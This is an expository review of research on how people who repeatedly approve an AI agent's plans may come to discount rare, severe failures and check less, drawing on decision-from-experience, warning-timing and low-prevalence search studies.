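Erev and colleagues fitted each model to a worker's choices in some blocks and used it to predict her choices in another. Both models allowed for some random errors. The small-samples model predicted better for 157 of the 246 workers, or 64%. It also better predicted the effect of recent outcomes. In the two groups they examined for this, workers were typically 16 percentage points more likely to choose an option if it had given the best result on the previous trial. The small-samples model predicted about the same difference, while the updating model predicted 41 points.

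Both models underestimated how often people repeat their previous choice. In these groups, workers did so about 80% of the time, while the models predicted between 53% and 71%. Erev and colleagues used simulations to show that ignoring this habit distorts the updating model more than the small-samples model. An updating model that included the habit might therefore have done better, but they did not test one. They claim only that random sampling approximates people's choices well, not that it describes how people make them.

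The 2004 experiment found that later draws had more influence than earlier ones, but Hertwig and Erev cite three later studies that found little or no recency effect. A reviewer's habit of repeating her last choice may matter as much as her memory of past outcomes. If she approved the previous plan, she may approve the next one without consulting her record.

### The choices that follow a failure

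In some experiments, people who have just suffered a rare loss from a gamble are especially likely to take it again within a few trials, and become more wary of it later. If they mainly relied on recent outcomes, they would be most wary just after the loss. Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015), in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, call this pattern the wavy recency effect. Erev illustrates it with 128 participants from two earlier studies, who made 100 choices with full feedback between a button that always gave 0 and a gamble with a rare, extreme outcome. Their response to the rare outcome was weakest three trials after it occurred and strongest 11 to 16 trials after.

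Plonsky and colleagues explain this by assuming that people look for patterns. A person recalls earlier occasions that resemble the present one, including in the order of the latest outcomes, and chooses what worked best then. In Erev's example, a participant chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that gains 1 point 90% of the time and loses 10 otherwise. The gamble is slightly worse on average. On trial 64, the participant compares the gamble's last three outcomes with earlier runs of three.

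If the last three outcomes were all gains, she will have about 44 matching occasions to draw on, and the gamble's average over them is about as likely to be positive as negative (49.5% against 50.5%). If one of the last three was a loss, she will have only about 5. A sample of 5 often contains no loss, so the chance of a positive average rises to about 60%, and the gamble looks better to her after a recent loss.

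Looking for patterns works well when outcomes depend on one another, but it is a mistake when they are independent. Erev gives the example of a button that repeatedly pays −1, −1, −1, +2. After 15 trials its average is −0.4, but anyone who has noticed the pattern will press it on trial 16. Hertwig and Erev make a similar point about firefighters, who seem to predict how a fire will behave by recalling similar fires. A reviewer may also have good reason to think that conditions have changed since a failure. If engineers have repaired the fault that caused it, the next plan may be safer.

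Some people also expect a rare event after a long run without one. Schlegelmilch, Wills and von Helversen's *Reward Count(s)* discusses this tendency, known as negative recency, in tasks where the rarer outcome occurs about a quarter of the time. It would make a reviewer less worried just after a failure and more worried as her clean record grew. These tasks involve much shorter runs, so they don't show whether anyone feels that a failure is due after hundreds of successes.

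The wavy effect probably applies to few reviewers. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect of rare events* (Plonsky and Erev, 2017) reports that rare losses produce the effect under full feedback but not under partial feedback, and a reviewer's situation is closer to partial feedback. The effect is more likely if she can see how rejected plans perform in a test environment, or if colleagues approve similar plans and she hears the results. Even then, with a 0.5% failure rate, she would have hardly any earlier failures to compare with the latest one, so the explanation does little to predict what she would do.

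### Failures that are hard to forget

The small-samples model described above assumes that every case is equally easy to recall. Experiments by Elliot Ludvig, Christopher Madan and Marcia Spetch give reason to doubt this. Participants repeatedly chose between a sure gain of 20 points and an even chance of 40 or nothing, and between a sure loss of 20 and an even chance of losing 40 or nothing. They gambled more often for gains than for losses, the reverse of what people usually do after reading the probabilities. The best and worst outcomes seemed to have too much influence. In memory tests, participants tended to name these extreme outcomes first and to overestimate how often they had occurred.

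We can add this to the model by supposing that a failure is m times as likely to come to mind as any single success. The probability that one draw from memory is a failure is then

q = m p / (m p + 1 − p)

When p is 0.005 and m is 10, q is about 4.8%. The table shows how often the reviewer would approve for different values of m.

| Cases drawn | All cases equally memorable | Failures 10 times as memorable | Failures 30 times as memorable |
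|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.5% | 78% | 50% |
| 20 | 90% | 38% | 6% |

A reviewer who draws 20 cases would reject most plans if failures were just over seven times as memorable as successes, while one who draws 5 would need failures to be about 30 times as memorable. That is plausible when a failure does 400 times as much harm as a success does good. Most people would forget thousands of routine approvals long before they forgot that an agent they had approved deleted a customer database.

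Ludvig and colleagues studied extreme outcomes that each occurred half the time, and the stakes were small. In Barron and Erev's experiment, the 32-point loss was both extreme and fairly rare, and participants still gambled about as often as the model predicts when all cases are equally memorable. But by the end they had suffered that loss about two dozen times, so it may have become routine, unlike a reviewer's first serious failure.

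A vivid memory affects a decision only if the reviewer thinks it is relevant. Erev and colleagues suggest that people try to rely on their most similar past experiences, and that random sampling approximates this well when they can't tell which experiences are most similar. A reviewer who remembers a failed database migration may give it no weight when she reviews a change to a web page. If she blames the failure on an older version of the agent, she may disregard it for every plan from the new version, even if the cause remains.

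### Failures that end the record

A single bad outcome may also stop a person from learning more about an option. Mark Twain remarked that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect and argue that it follows from any process that repeats what has succeeded. A person who overrates an option keeps choosing it and may find out that she was wrong, but a person who underrates it avoids it and gets no further results that could change her mind. Learning is therefore biased against risky or new options, even if the learner does not particularly dislike risk.

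In the strictest case, a reviewer approves plans until she sees a failure and rejects every plan after that. After 100 plans, only 61 in 100 reviewers would have seen no failures and still be approving plans. An organisation that asked its active approvers whether they had seen failures would hear of none, because the reviewers who had seen one would have stopped approving.

A reviewer who stops approving after the first failure is too late to protect the organisation from that loss, which is about twice what a reviewer gains, on average, before it happens. If a failure lost the organisation only 100 units, stopping would be a mistake, because a reviewer who was unlucky in her first week would miss the gains from approving for as long as she kept rejecting.

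According to Denrell and March, the bias weakens when people learn slowly or imprecisely, or remember less reliably. A reviewer who partly forgets a failure is more likely to give good plans another chance. She is also more likely to persist with plans that lose value in the long run, which Denrell and March treat as the trade-off for a weaker bias.

Barron and Erev's results offer only weak support for a hot stove effect. With partial feedback, a bad result could have put participants off the gamble for a while. In four of the five problems in the earlier table, they gambled less often than the five-draw model predicts. The exception was the problem with the 32-point loss, the outcome most likely to put them off. But the safe option in that problem also lost points every time, so participants couldn't escape losses by avoiding the gamble.

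### When a failure makes a reviewer more cautious

A reviewer's response to a failure probably depends on how much harm it did, whether she can stop approving, and what she hears about other plans. These are inferences from experiments with gambles, in which participants didn't have to explain a decision to a manager or clean up after a mistake.

If she approved a plan that did serious damage, she is likely to become more cautious. She will remember the failure easily, and if rejecting plans is easy, she may see few new successes to set against it. Reliance on small samples should matter more when failures are mild enough to become routine, such as an agent's plan that wastes an afternoon. She may have seen dozens of these and could describe them if asked, but few will come to mind when she considers the next plan. A serious failure that she read about in an incident report may also not come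 to mind, because it isn't among her own cases.

The hot stove effect also depends on her being free to reject plans. If her team relies on the agent to meet its deadlines, she may have to start approving again within days. Her successes then accumulate again, with an average of 199 before the next failure if the failure rate is 0.5%. Reports from colleagues who keep approving would have a similar effect, because most would be about plans that went well.

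In the running example, failures are very rare and very severe. The losses Barron and Erev studied were frequent and modest, so they are a poor guide to how a reviewer would behave after causing such a failure. She might well become too cautious for a time. The small-samples model is a better guide to how she treats the minor failures she sees every week, including those that could have been much worse.

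## How people combine a stated risk with their own record of success

A repeat approver has both a stated probability and past outcomes to go on, while most participants in the experiments described so far had only one or the other. Suppose she has read that 0.5% of an AI agent's plans fail, and has since approved 200 of them without a failure. She may be right to trust the agent more than she did at first, but how much more depends on how good the evidence for the 0.5% is and how closely her past cases resemble the next plan. In experiments that give people both kinds of information, many shift towards the risky option within a few choices, even when the stated probability is exact and the outcomes add no information about it.

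### What a clean record should do to a stated risk

Given the odds of a clean record worked out earlier, a reviewer needs about 600 clean approvals to rule out the stated 0.5% at the 95% level. Even then, she couldn't conclude that approving is worthwhile, because the true rate might be 0.4%, and approving in the running example would still lose 0.6 units on average. She would need 1,200 clean approvals to rule out the break-even rate of 1 in 401.

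As a rule of thumb, n cases without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. After 100 clean approvals, her record is still compatible with a rate of almost 3%, nearly six times the stated figure.

A reviewer who only has to decide about the next plan doesn't need this much proof. She needs her best estimate of the failure rate, and Bayes' theorem shows how to get one from the stated figure and her record together. A convenient way to describe a belief about an unknown rate p is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to

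p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

Its mean is a / (a + b). We can think of a as the number of failures behind the belief and b as the number of successes. Each new success multiplies the density by 1 − p and so adds 1 to b, while each failure multiplies it by p and adds 1 to a. After n clean approvals, the reviewer's estimate of the failure rate is

a / (a + b + n)

In the running example, the expected value of approving is 1 − 401p. This is linear in p, so only the mean of her belief about p matters for a single decision.

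If the agent's developer saw one failure in 200 test runs, Beta(1, 199) roughly describes a belief based on that evidence. If the developer saw 10 failures in 2,000 runs, Beta(10, 1990) is more suitable. Both have a mean of 0.5%, but the chance that the true rate is below the break-even point is 39% under the weaker belief and about 3% under the stronger one.

| Clean approvals | Estimate from Beta(1, 199) | Average result of approving | Estimate from Beta(10, 1990) | Average result of approving |
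|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | −1.005 | 0.50% | −1.005 |
| 100 | 0.33% | −0.34 | 0.48% | −0.91 |
| 200 | 0.25% | 0.00 | 0.45% | −0.82 |
| 500 | 0.14% | +0.43 | 0.40% | −0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | +0.67 | 0.33% | −0.34 |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | +0.82 | 0.25% | 0.00 |

Approving becomes worthwhile after about 200 clean cases with the weaker belief and about 2,000 with the stronger one. A single failure raises either threshold by 401 cases, so a reviewer who starts from Beta(1, 199) and sees one failure needs about 600 approvals in total.

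A reviewer who followed this rule strictly would reject every plan, so she would never collect the record. Her clean cases may instead come from plans she approved before anyone told her about the risk, or from watching the agent work in a test environment. She may also have approved some plans to learn more. If she expects thousands of similar plans, a few early approvals can be worth their expected loss, because there is a fair chance that the true risk is lower than the stated figure.

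### Records that are worth less than their length

The calculation assumes that every past case is equally informative about the next one, which is false if plans differ in risk. If 90% of an agent's plans are routine and never fail, while the other 10% change a production database and fail 5% of the time, the average failure rate is 0.5%. A reviewer with 200 clean approvals would have seen only about 20 database changes, and only those help her estimate the risk of the next database change.

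If her belief about database changes carries as much weight as having seen one failure in 20 tests, 20 clean cases lower her estimate from 5% to 2.5%. Approving another would then lose about 9 units on average. She would need more than 380 clean database changes before approving one became worthwhile, which means about 3,800 approvals if one plan in ten is a database change. She could safely have approved every routine plan from the start, even though going by the stated average would have meant rejecting them.

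A record also loses value when the system changes. If the developer replaces the model behind the agent, the reviewer has to judge how much her old cases still count. If she counts each as a fifth of a case, 1,000 clean approvals of the old version are worth 200 of the new one. But the change may also have made the stated risk obsolete. Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience*, point out that descriptions usually take longer to update than experience, and may never have fitted local conditions. They cite a UK hospital where doctors' experience of mortality differed from estimates that relied on American research.

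Failures that surface late have a more predictable effect. If only a quarter of the failures among her approved plans would have surfaced by now, 200 clean approvals count as only about 50. Under the weaker belief, they lower an estimate of 0.5% to 0.4%, and she would need about 800 clean approvals to reach the break-even point. If she never hears about failures because another team repairs the damage, her clean record contains no information about the risk, however long it gets.

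### Adding feedback to a stated probability

In laboratory gambles, the stated probability is normally exact and the draws are independent. A participant who believes the experimenter therefore has no reason to revise her estimate of the odds after seeing outcomes. If her choices change anyway, something other than Bayesian learning is responsible.

Jessup, Bishara and Busemeyer (2008), in *Feedback Produces Divergence from Prospect Theory in Descriptive Choice*, tested this with a repeated gambling task in which every participant could read the outcomes and probabilities. One group also saw the result of each choice, and it gave small probabilities less weight than the group without feedback did. *Description- versus experience-based choice* notes that sampling error can't fully explain the difference. A need to explore can't fully explain it either, because the participants already knew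 what each option could pay.

Jessup and colleagues also fitted models to each person's choices and found that feedback moved decision weights towards the true probabilities. So the feedback group underweighted rare events compared with the group without feedback, but not necessarily compared with the actual odds. Prospect theory gives a stated 0.5% risk a weight of about 2.5%. If feedback lowered a reviewer's weight to 0.5%, she would still reject plans in the running example, but her decision would now be based on the actual probability. She would start approving them only if the weight fell below about 0.25%.

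The gambles in that experiment involved gains. In *Feedback Influences Discriminability and Attractiveness Components of Probability Weighting in Descriptive Choice*, Goyal and Miyapuram (2019) compared choices with and without feedback for both gains and losses. They again found that feedback led people to underweight small probabilities.

A 2017 experiment that Erev describes, which he ran with Ert, Plonsky and colleagues, shows how quickly feedback can change people's choices. Participants chose 25 times between a sure loss of 1 shekel and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They knew the odds throughout, but saw no results for the first five choices. After that, they saw the results of both options. The share choosing the gamble rose from 49% before the feedback to 65% after five rounds of it.

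Five rounds contain no loss 77% of the time, so most participants had seen no losses when they shifted. This short record gave them no new information about a risk they already knew to be 1 in 20. Switching didn't lose them anything on average, though, because both options had an average cost of 1 shekel per choice. Participants also had almost no initial preference for the sure loss, which 51% chose. Erev contrasts this with Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 result for a rarer loss, in which only 20% of people making hypothetical choices preferred a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000 to a sure loss of 5.

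In *Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description*, Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011) compared people who had only descriptions, only experience, or both. People with both chose much like people with only experience. Lejarraga and Gonzalez inferred that people neglect a description when they can see outcomes for themselves.

Weiss-Cohen and colleagues see a problem with the inference that people neglect a description once they have seen outcomes for themselves. In this experiment the description and the outcomes agreed, so a participant who used both would choose much as she would have from the outcomes alone. To test for neglect, researchers have to give people a description that disagrees with what they see. If the inference were right, warning reviewers of a tail risk would stop protecting an organisation as soon as they had a few results of their own.

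### More risk before the first result

Another possibility is that the prospect of feedback changes people's choices before they have any record. In *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026) ran seven experiments with 540 participants, who could always see the odds. In the main design, participants chose between a sure number of points and a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a larger number. They faced each problem ten times in a row with feedback and ten times without it.

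People gambled more with feedback, whether or not gambling was the better choice, and feedback didn't help them choose the option with the higher expected value. In the experiments where people were told in advance whether they would get feedback, the difference in gambling generally appeared at the very first choice, before anyone had seen a result. Without the announcement, it appeared only at the second or third choice. When Nasioulas and colleagues reanalysed suitable problems from the 2017 data, collected from 446 people, they again found slightly more gambling with feedback (42% compared with 38%) and no improvement in the quality of choices.

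They propose two motives for the increase in gambling. When people see only the result of the option they chose (partial feedback), they may gamble out of curiosity, because they can't otherwise find out how the gamble would turn out. When they see both results (full feedback), they may gamble to avoid the regret of learning that a gamble they declined would have paid off. In support of this, the increase under full feedback was larger for gambles that were more likely to pay, while under partial feedback it was about the same for all gambles.

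A reviewer could have either motive. If she rejects a plan, she will probably never know whether it would have worked. But she may regret her caution if a colleague approves a similar plan and it succeeds, which it nearly always will if 99.5% of plans succeed. So from her first day, she might approve more plans than the stated risk justifies. Researchers who looked only at her later approvals could wrongly attribute them to her record of success.

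Nasioulas and colleagues also tested whether good results encouraged people to repeat a gamble. On the whole, people were less likely to gamble again after winning than after getting nothing, as if they thought a second win was unlikely. For gambles that paid 90% of the time, the previous result made no difference. This is evidence against the idea that each success builds confidence. But it is weak evidence about a reviewer's confidence after hundreds of approvals, because the runs were only ten choices long and almost all the gambles involved gains, with probabilities far from those of a rare failure.

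### When people keep using the description

Weiss-Cohen and colleagues created a conflict between description and experience, which Lejarraga and Gonzalez's experiment lacked. In their first experiment, 172 online participants chose between a button that paid a sure 2 points and one that paid 5 points either 80% or 20% of the time. Some participants saw a label with the wrong probability, such as 80% for a button that paid 20% of the time. The instructions warned that the results might not match the labels and told participants to judge each button by what it paid. Participants who were given experience with the buttons made 100 choices and saw the results of both each time.

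Across three such experiments, experience influenced choices most, but people still gave the description some weight after many trials. In the first, participants with false labels earned an average bonus of 67 cents, compared with 74 cents for those with accurate labels. The false labels would not have reduced their earnings if they had ignored them, as the instructions more or less invited them to do.

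Weiss-Cohen and colleagues modelled these choices by assuming that people give a description less weight as their results make it less plausible. The conflict in the experiment was extreme. Participants who had read that the chance of winning was 80% saw exactly two wins in each set of ten draws, and the chance of two or fewer wins in ten at 80% is about 1 in 13,000. By contrast, if a stated 0.5% risk of failure is true, 100 approvals have a 61% chance of producing no failures, so a reviewer who discounted descriptions only when her results made them implausible would hardly discount this one.

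The same researchers later asked when an accurate description is useful. *Task complexity moderates the influence of descriptions in decisions from experience* (Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2018) used the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game for studying how people learn from gains and losses. Participants draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks gain an average of 25 points per card and two lose an average of 25. One of the losing decks is tempting because it gains 100 points nine times out of ten and loses 1,150 the tenth time.

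Half of the 100 participants saw the contents of each deck written below it. They chose the good decks 74% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. The difference was still 15 percentage points in the last 20 draws, when both groups had plenty of experience. A second experiment with shuffled cards gave almost the same result. The measure combines the two losing decks, so it doesn't show whether the descriptions specifically helped people avoid the rare large loss.

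A third experiment, with 540 participants, varied the number of decks and the number of different outcomes in each deck. The table shows how many percentage points descriptions added to the share of good choices.

| Number of decks or outcomes | Increase, by number of decks | Increase, by number of outcomes per deck |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 12.3 | 13.4 |
| 6 | 7.4 | −0.6 |

Descriptions helped most in tasks of medium complexity. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues suggest that people learn simple tasks quickly without help, and that descriptions of very complex tasks become too long to use. The evidence is clearer for the number of outcomes than for the number of decks, since the differences between two, four and six decks could be due to chance.

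Approving a plan resembles the simple tasks in having two options and three possible results, but it is harder to learn from experience. Participants could learn the simplest version that way because each outcome came up half the time, whereas nobody can learn a 0.5% failure rate from 100 approvals. If people rely on descriptions when learning from experience is slow, the stated risk should keep much of its influence on a reviewer. However, she may not notice how slowly she is learning, because she has a clean record and seems to be doing well, unlike a card player whose losses show her that she hasn't mastered the game.

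A description can also keep influencing a decision because another person has read it. *When Experience Meets Description* reports experiments with pairs in which one member read a description of a gamble and the other observed its outcomes. The members made concessions to reach joint decisions, and the pairs weighted rare events more accurately than individuals did. A reviewer who has both kinds of information has nobody to bargain with and may not make the same compromise.

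### Warnings that arrive after safe experience

Organisations often discover a risk after people have started taking it. By Bayes' theorem, a warning followed by 50 safe results should lead to the same estimate of the risk as 50 safe results followed by the warning. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, tested whether people behave this way.

In the first study, 62 students chose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents but carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. Half of the students read a warning about this loss before they started. The others read it after 50 choices and were also told that the risk had been there from the start. At that point, both groups had read the same warning and seen feedback from 50 choices.

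In the second half, the students who read the warning late chose the risky button 19% more often than those who had read it early. The difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Barron and colleagues excluded the four students who lost the $15, so nobody in the comparison had seen the rare event.

Fifty safe results are almost no evidence against a 1-in-1,000 risk, since they would occur 95% of the time if the warning were true. Still, the late group weren't making worse choices, because the risky button paid 11.5 cents on average and anyone who cared only about average earnings should have kept pressing it. The study shows that the timing of a warning can matter, but it doesn't show that people who receive it late take too much risk.

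The timing of the warning could also have a rational effect. Students warned early pressed the risky button less in the first half, so they saw fewer safe results from it. Barron and colleagues controlled for this in three of their four later studies by showing what both buttons would have paid, and the effect of timing remained. It also remained when participants didn't learn until the end whether their risk-taking had cost them anything, which resembles a reviewer's position when failures surface late.

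They found two reasons for this. People gave the warning more weight in later choices if it was the first thing they learned. An early warning also made them start cautiously, and they tended to continue as they had begun. The online workers in the previous section had a similar habit. A reviewer who reads about a risk after 200 approvals has to break a habit as well as revise an estimate.

Data on prescription drugs show a similar pattern. In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration put its strongest warning on cisapride, a stomach drug, after 61 reported incidents and four deaths. First-time use fell by 17%, while repeat use rose by 2%. Barron and colleagues caution that the groups may have differed in other ways. Repeat users may also have had a good reason to continue. If the danger depended on a person's other illnesses and medicines, someone who had taken the drug safely for a year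 had evidence about her own risk that a new patient lacked.

The example from music piracy is weaker. After the recording industry sued 261 people in 2003, downloading fell by 14%, but the average number of files per user rose from 59 to 63. Barron and colleagues take this as a sign that the lawsuits had less effect on experienced downloaders, but the average would have risen even if heavy users had changed nothing, because light users stopped.

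For reviewers, it matters in practice whether they read about a tail risk before their first approval. If a developer publishes a failure rate six months after releasing an agent, its heaviest users will already have the longest records without a failure and the strongest habit of approving. They are also likely to be the people their colleagues ask for advice. Nobody in these studies was approving another party's plans, so it is uncertain how far the effect carries over to reviewers.

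### Repeated summaries of what happened

If a reviewer's own record misleads her because it is short, showing her the results of everyone's approvals, including the failures, may not correct the problem. Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015), in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, found that this kind of information can make people take more risk.

Participants made 200 choices on a screen with two areas of 130 buttons each. In the safe area, a button usually cost 2 pence, with a 0.5% chance of costing 8 pence. In the risky area, it cost 1 penny 99.5% of the time and 200 pence otherwise. The two areas cost about the same on average, and the exact probabilities stayed on the screen throughout.

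One group saw only the results of their own choices. A second group also saw, every other round, the result of one randomly chosen button in each area. A third saw how many of the 130 buttons in each area had lost each amount. In the first experiment, with 89 students at the University of Essex, the second group chose the risky area 39% more often than the first group, and the third group chose it 34% more often than the first.

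Sampling error can't explain this. Across 100 summaries, a student would have read about 13,000 results from the risky area, including about 65 large losses. Almost half of the summaries contained at least one. Yechiam and colleagues argue that people respond to how often an option does better, and each summary showed the risky area doing better in nearly every case. When they replaced the rare loss with one that happened half the time, the summaries had no effect.

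Students took slightly less risk on the next choice after a summary that included large losses, though the difference could be due to chance. Two or more losses had no more effect than one. Students seem to have noticed whether there were any losses but paid little attention to how many.

The third experiment is closer to a repeat approver's situation than any other described so far. Seventy students at Indiana University made 400 choices, and the rare loss was now 300 cents, which made the risky area about 25% worse on average. Only the risky area had summaries. Students who saw them chose that area 16% more often than those who didn't, and single results raised that rate by 22%. The students could read on the screen that the chance of the large loss was 0.5%, but the risky area would have had the better average result only if that chance were below about 0.34%.

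The statistics are less convincing than the design. The overall effect was only marginally significant in this experiment and in the second, which used the original 200-unit loss. Pooling the two brought the effect to about the usual threshold for significance. The stakes were also small. A student who always chose the risky area would have ended the experiment only about $1.86 worse off than one who always chose the safe area. With more at stake, as with a customer database, a person might well be more careful.

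Even so, the result is a reason for caution about dashboards. A reviewer who sees "129 of 130 plans succeeded" every morning may mainly notice that approving nearly always works, even though the display is accurate and includes the failure. The small-samples model suggests a similar outcome, since most of the results the display adds to her memory are successes. Yechiam and colleagues didn't test summaries that also showed the losses from failures alongside the gains from successes, so their findings don't count against every kind of report.

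### When the discount is a mistake

The table below applies the earlier formula to four reviewers. Each has read that 0.5% of plans fail and has since approved 300 plans without a failure.

| Evidence behind the stated 0.5% | What her record is worth | Estimate now | Average result of approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | nothing | 0.50% | −1.005 |
| 10 failures in 2,000 comparable tests | 300 cases | 0.43% | −0.74 |
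| 1 failure in 200 comparable tests | 300 cases | 0.20% | +0.20 |
| 1 failure in 200 comparable tests, a quarter of failures known by now | 75 cases | 0.36% | −0.46 |

All four might approve the next plan and explain that they have never had a problem, but only the third would be right. An observer who saw only their approvals couldn't tell them apart, so rising approval of AI-written code, for example, isn't by itself evidence that people are underweighting the risk.

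The size of the loss also matters. If a failure lost only 100 units, a reviewer who relied on the description alone and weighted a 0.5% risk as 2.5% would wrongly reject every plan. If a few weeks of good results then lowered that weight to the true 0.5%, or even to 0.25%, she would make better decisions.

The same shift does serious harm when the loss is 400 units. A stated figure is most likely to be accurate when it comes from thousands of tests, and a reviewer would need a record of similar length to overturn it, but the experiments suggest that people can change their choices after a handful of results. The danger is therefore greatest for well-measured risks with very large losses, where 100 or 200 clean approvals feel like a lot of experience but should barely change the reviewer's estimate.

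## Why people check less when failures are rare

In the running example, the reviewer could only approve or reject a plan. In practice, she can also read the plan first and reject it only if she finds something dangerous. A reviewer who reads carefully can use an agent whose plans fail 0.5% of the time and still avoid most of the losses. But reading takes effort every time and rarely reveals a problem, so a clean record may lead her to check less as well as approve more.

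### Discounting a risk and missing a case

Suppose an agent proposes a 30-step plan, and step 19 deletes the only backup of a customer database. One reviewer notices the step and knows it could do serious damage, but she discounts the risk and approves it because similar steps have always turned out well. Another reviewer skims the plan and misses step 19, but would have rejected the plan if a colleague had pointed the step out.

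A reviewer who acts as if failures almost never happen has little reason to search for one, so she is more likely to miss it. She can also miss one without discounting the risk, perhaps because she is tired or the plan is hard to follow. She can discount the risk without changing her opinion of it. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, found that people can overestimate a rare event when they judge its probability and still underweight it when they choose. So a reviewer might say that 1 plan in 100 fails, twice the stated figure, and still approve the next one unread.

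Reviewers who check less also see less evidence that checking is worthwhile. If each plan has a 1 in 200 chance of failing, and careful reading always reveals a failure in advance, a reviewer who reads 200 plans has a 63% chance of catching at least one failure. If she reads only 20 of them, the chance is just under 10%. Until she hears about the failures she let through, those plans count as successes in her record.

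### Checking as a repeated choice

To add checking to the running example, suppose that reading a plan takes 0.2 units (12 minutes, if a unit is an hour of work) and that the reader catches every plan that would fail.

| Option | If the plan would succeed (99.5%) | If the plan would fail (0.5%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve without reading | +1 | −400 | −1.005 |
| Read, then decide | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.795 |
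| Reject without reading | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reading is clearly the best policy on average, but approving without reading gives a better result 99.5% of the time. A reviewer who recalls five past cases, as in the small-samples model, will find no failure among them 97.5% of the time and then approve the next plan unread. In this model, making checks easier hardly helps, because even if reading took only 0.01 units of effort, not reading would still look better in every sample without a failure.

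In *Click Or Skip*, Roth, Wänke and Erev (2016) tested whether this is how people decide to make checks that take almost no effort. One of their examples is a lorry driver who set out from Turkey for Gibraltar and arrived at Gibraltar Point, a nature reserve on the east coast of England. Pressing the "show route" button once would have revealed the mistake.

In each of the first three experiments, 48 participants chose 100 times between "Check" and "Continue". They didn't know the probabilities or the cost of checking, but after every choice they saw what each option would have paid. Both options took the same number of clicks, so participants couldn't save effort by skipping the check.

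The first experiment imitated an online contract with a 10% chance of hidden charges. Participants who continued without checking gained 2 points if there were no charges and lost 11 if there were. Checking deducted 1 point and cancelled any charges. On the first trial, 71% of participants checked, but only 54% did on the second and 23% on the third. By then, about four in five would have seen no hidden charges. The checking rate later recovered somewhat and averaged 41% over all 100 trials.

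In the other two experiments, checking usually gave the better result but was worse on average. One simulated reading a text message while driving, and the other continuing to search after finding a hotel offer, at the risk of losing it.

| Situation | Average if they continued | Average if they checked | Trials in which checking did better | Predicted checking | Observed checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
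| Hidden charges | 0.7 | 0.8 | 10% | 34% | 41% |
| Text message | 0 | −0.1 | 90% | 64% | 64% |
| Hotel offer | 2.0 | 1.9 | 90% | 64% | 64% |

The predictions come from a small-samples model in which people recall between one and nine past trials. Participants checked too little in the first situation and too much in the other two, so a general dislike of checking can't explain the results. But they lost only 0.1 points per trial on average through these mistakes, whereas a reviewer who stops reading plans in the running example loses 1.8 units per plan.

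A fourth experiment, with 40 participants, compared two ways to encourage checking. Participants could take a gamble with a 10% chance of winning 10 points and a 90% chance of losing 1, decline it, or pay to check whether it would win. Checking gave the best average result, but on any single trial one of the other two choices would have given the same result without the cost. Participants checked only 17.7% of the time. When Roth and colleagues cut the cost by 80%, the rate rose to 27.3%. When they instead added a small bonus for checking, worth the same on average as the cost cut, the rate rose to 60%. With the bonus, checking gave the best result in three out of four trials.

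If reviewers respond in the same way, a reviewer may keep reading the plans of an agent that often makes small mistakes, because she usually finds something worth correcting. As developers remove those mistakes, she loses the regular reward for checking, even if rare disastrous plans are as likely as before.

In 2006, Yechiam, Erev and Barron described a similar change outside the laboratory. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for a radio with a detachable panel to deter thieves. After only two weeks, most had stopped detaching it. Two weeks without a theft is almost no evidence that theft is unlikely, so this looks like the same reliance on common outcomes. But some drivers may have stopped because carrying the panel was more of a nuisance than they expected.

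### Missing rare targets while looking for them

Even when people look, they find a smaller share of targets if targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence means the share of cases that contain a target. In the best-known demonstration (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), searchers missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence and 30% at 1% prevalence, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). The effect also occurs in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and cancers in mammograms. Training doesn't prevent it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers.

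*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets at a prevalence of 10% or below. In the running example, a reviewer who missed 40% of failing plans would lose 0.8 units per plan to those failures. That would cancel the whole benefit of reading, leaving her no better off than if she rejected every plan.

One proposed cause is that people require more evidence before they report a target. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgments, separates this from the ability to tell targets from other things. The two measures are

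d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of targets that a person reports, and F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of target-free cases in which she reports a target. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, increases with her ability to tell targets from target-free cases. The criterion, c, increases with the amount of evidence she needs before she reports a target.

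*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches at a prevalence of 1–30%, mostly between 2% and 5%, with searches at about 50%. People's criterion for reporting a target was 1.80 standard deviations higher at low prevalence, while their sensitivity didn't differ reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with usable data and small studies tended to report the largest shifts. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies explain the larger shifts in small studies better than unpublished null results do.

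Whether a higher criterion is a mistake depends on what each error costs. The evidence in a plan has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is in a failing plan than in a safe one. To maximise her average result, a reviewer should reject a plan when this ratio exceeds

(odds against failure) × (cost of rejecting a safe plan) / (cost of approving a failing one)

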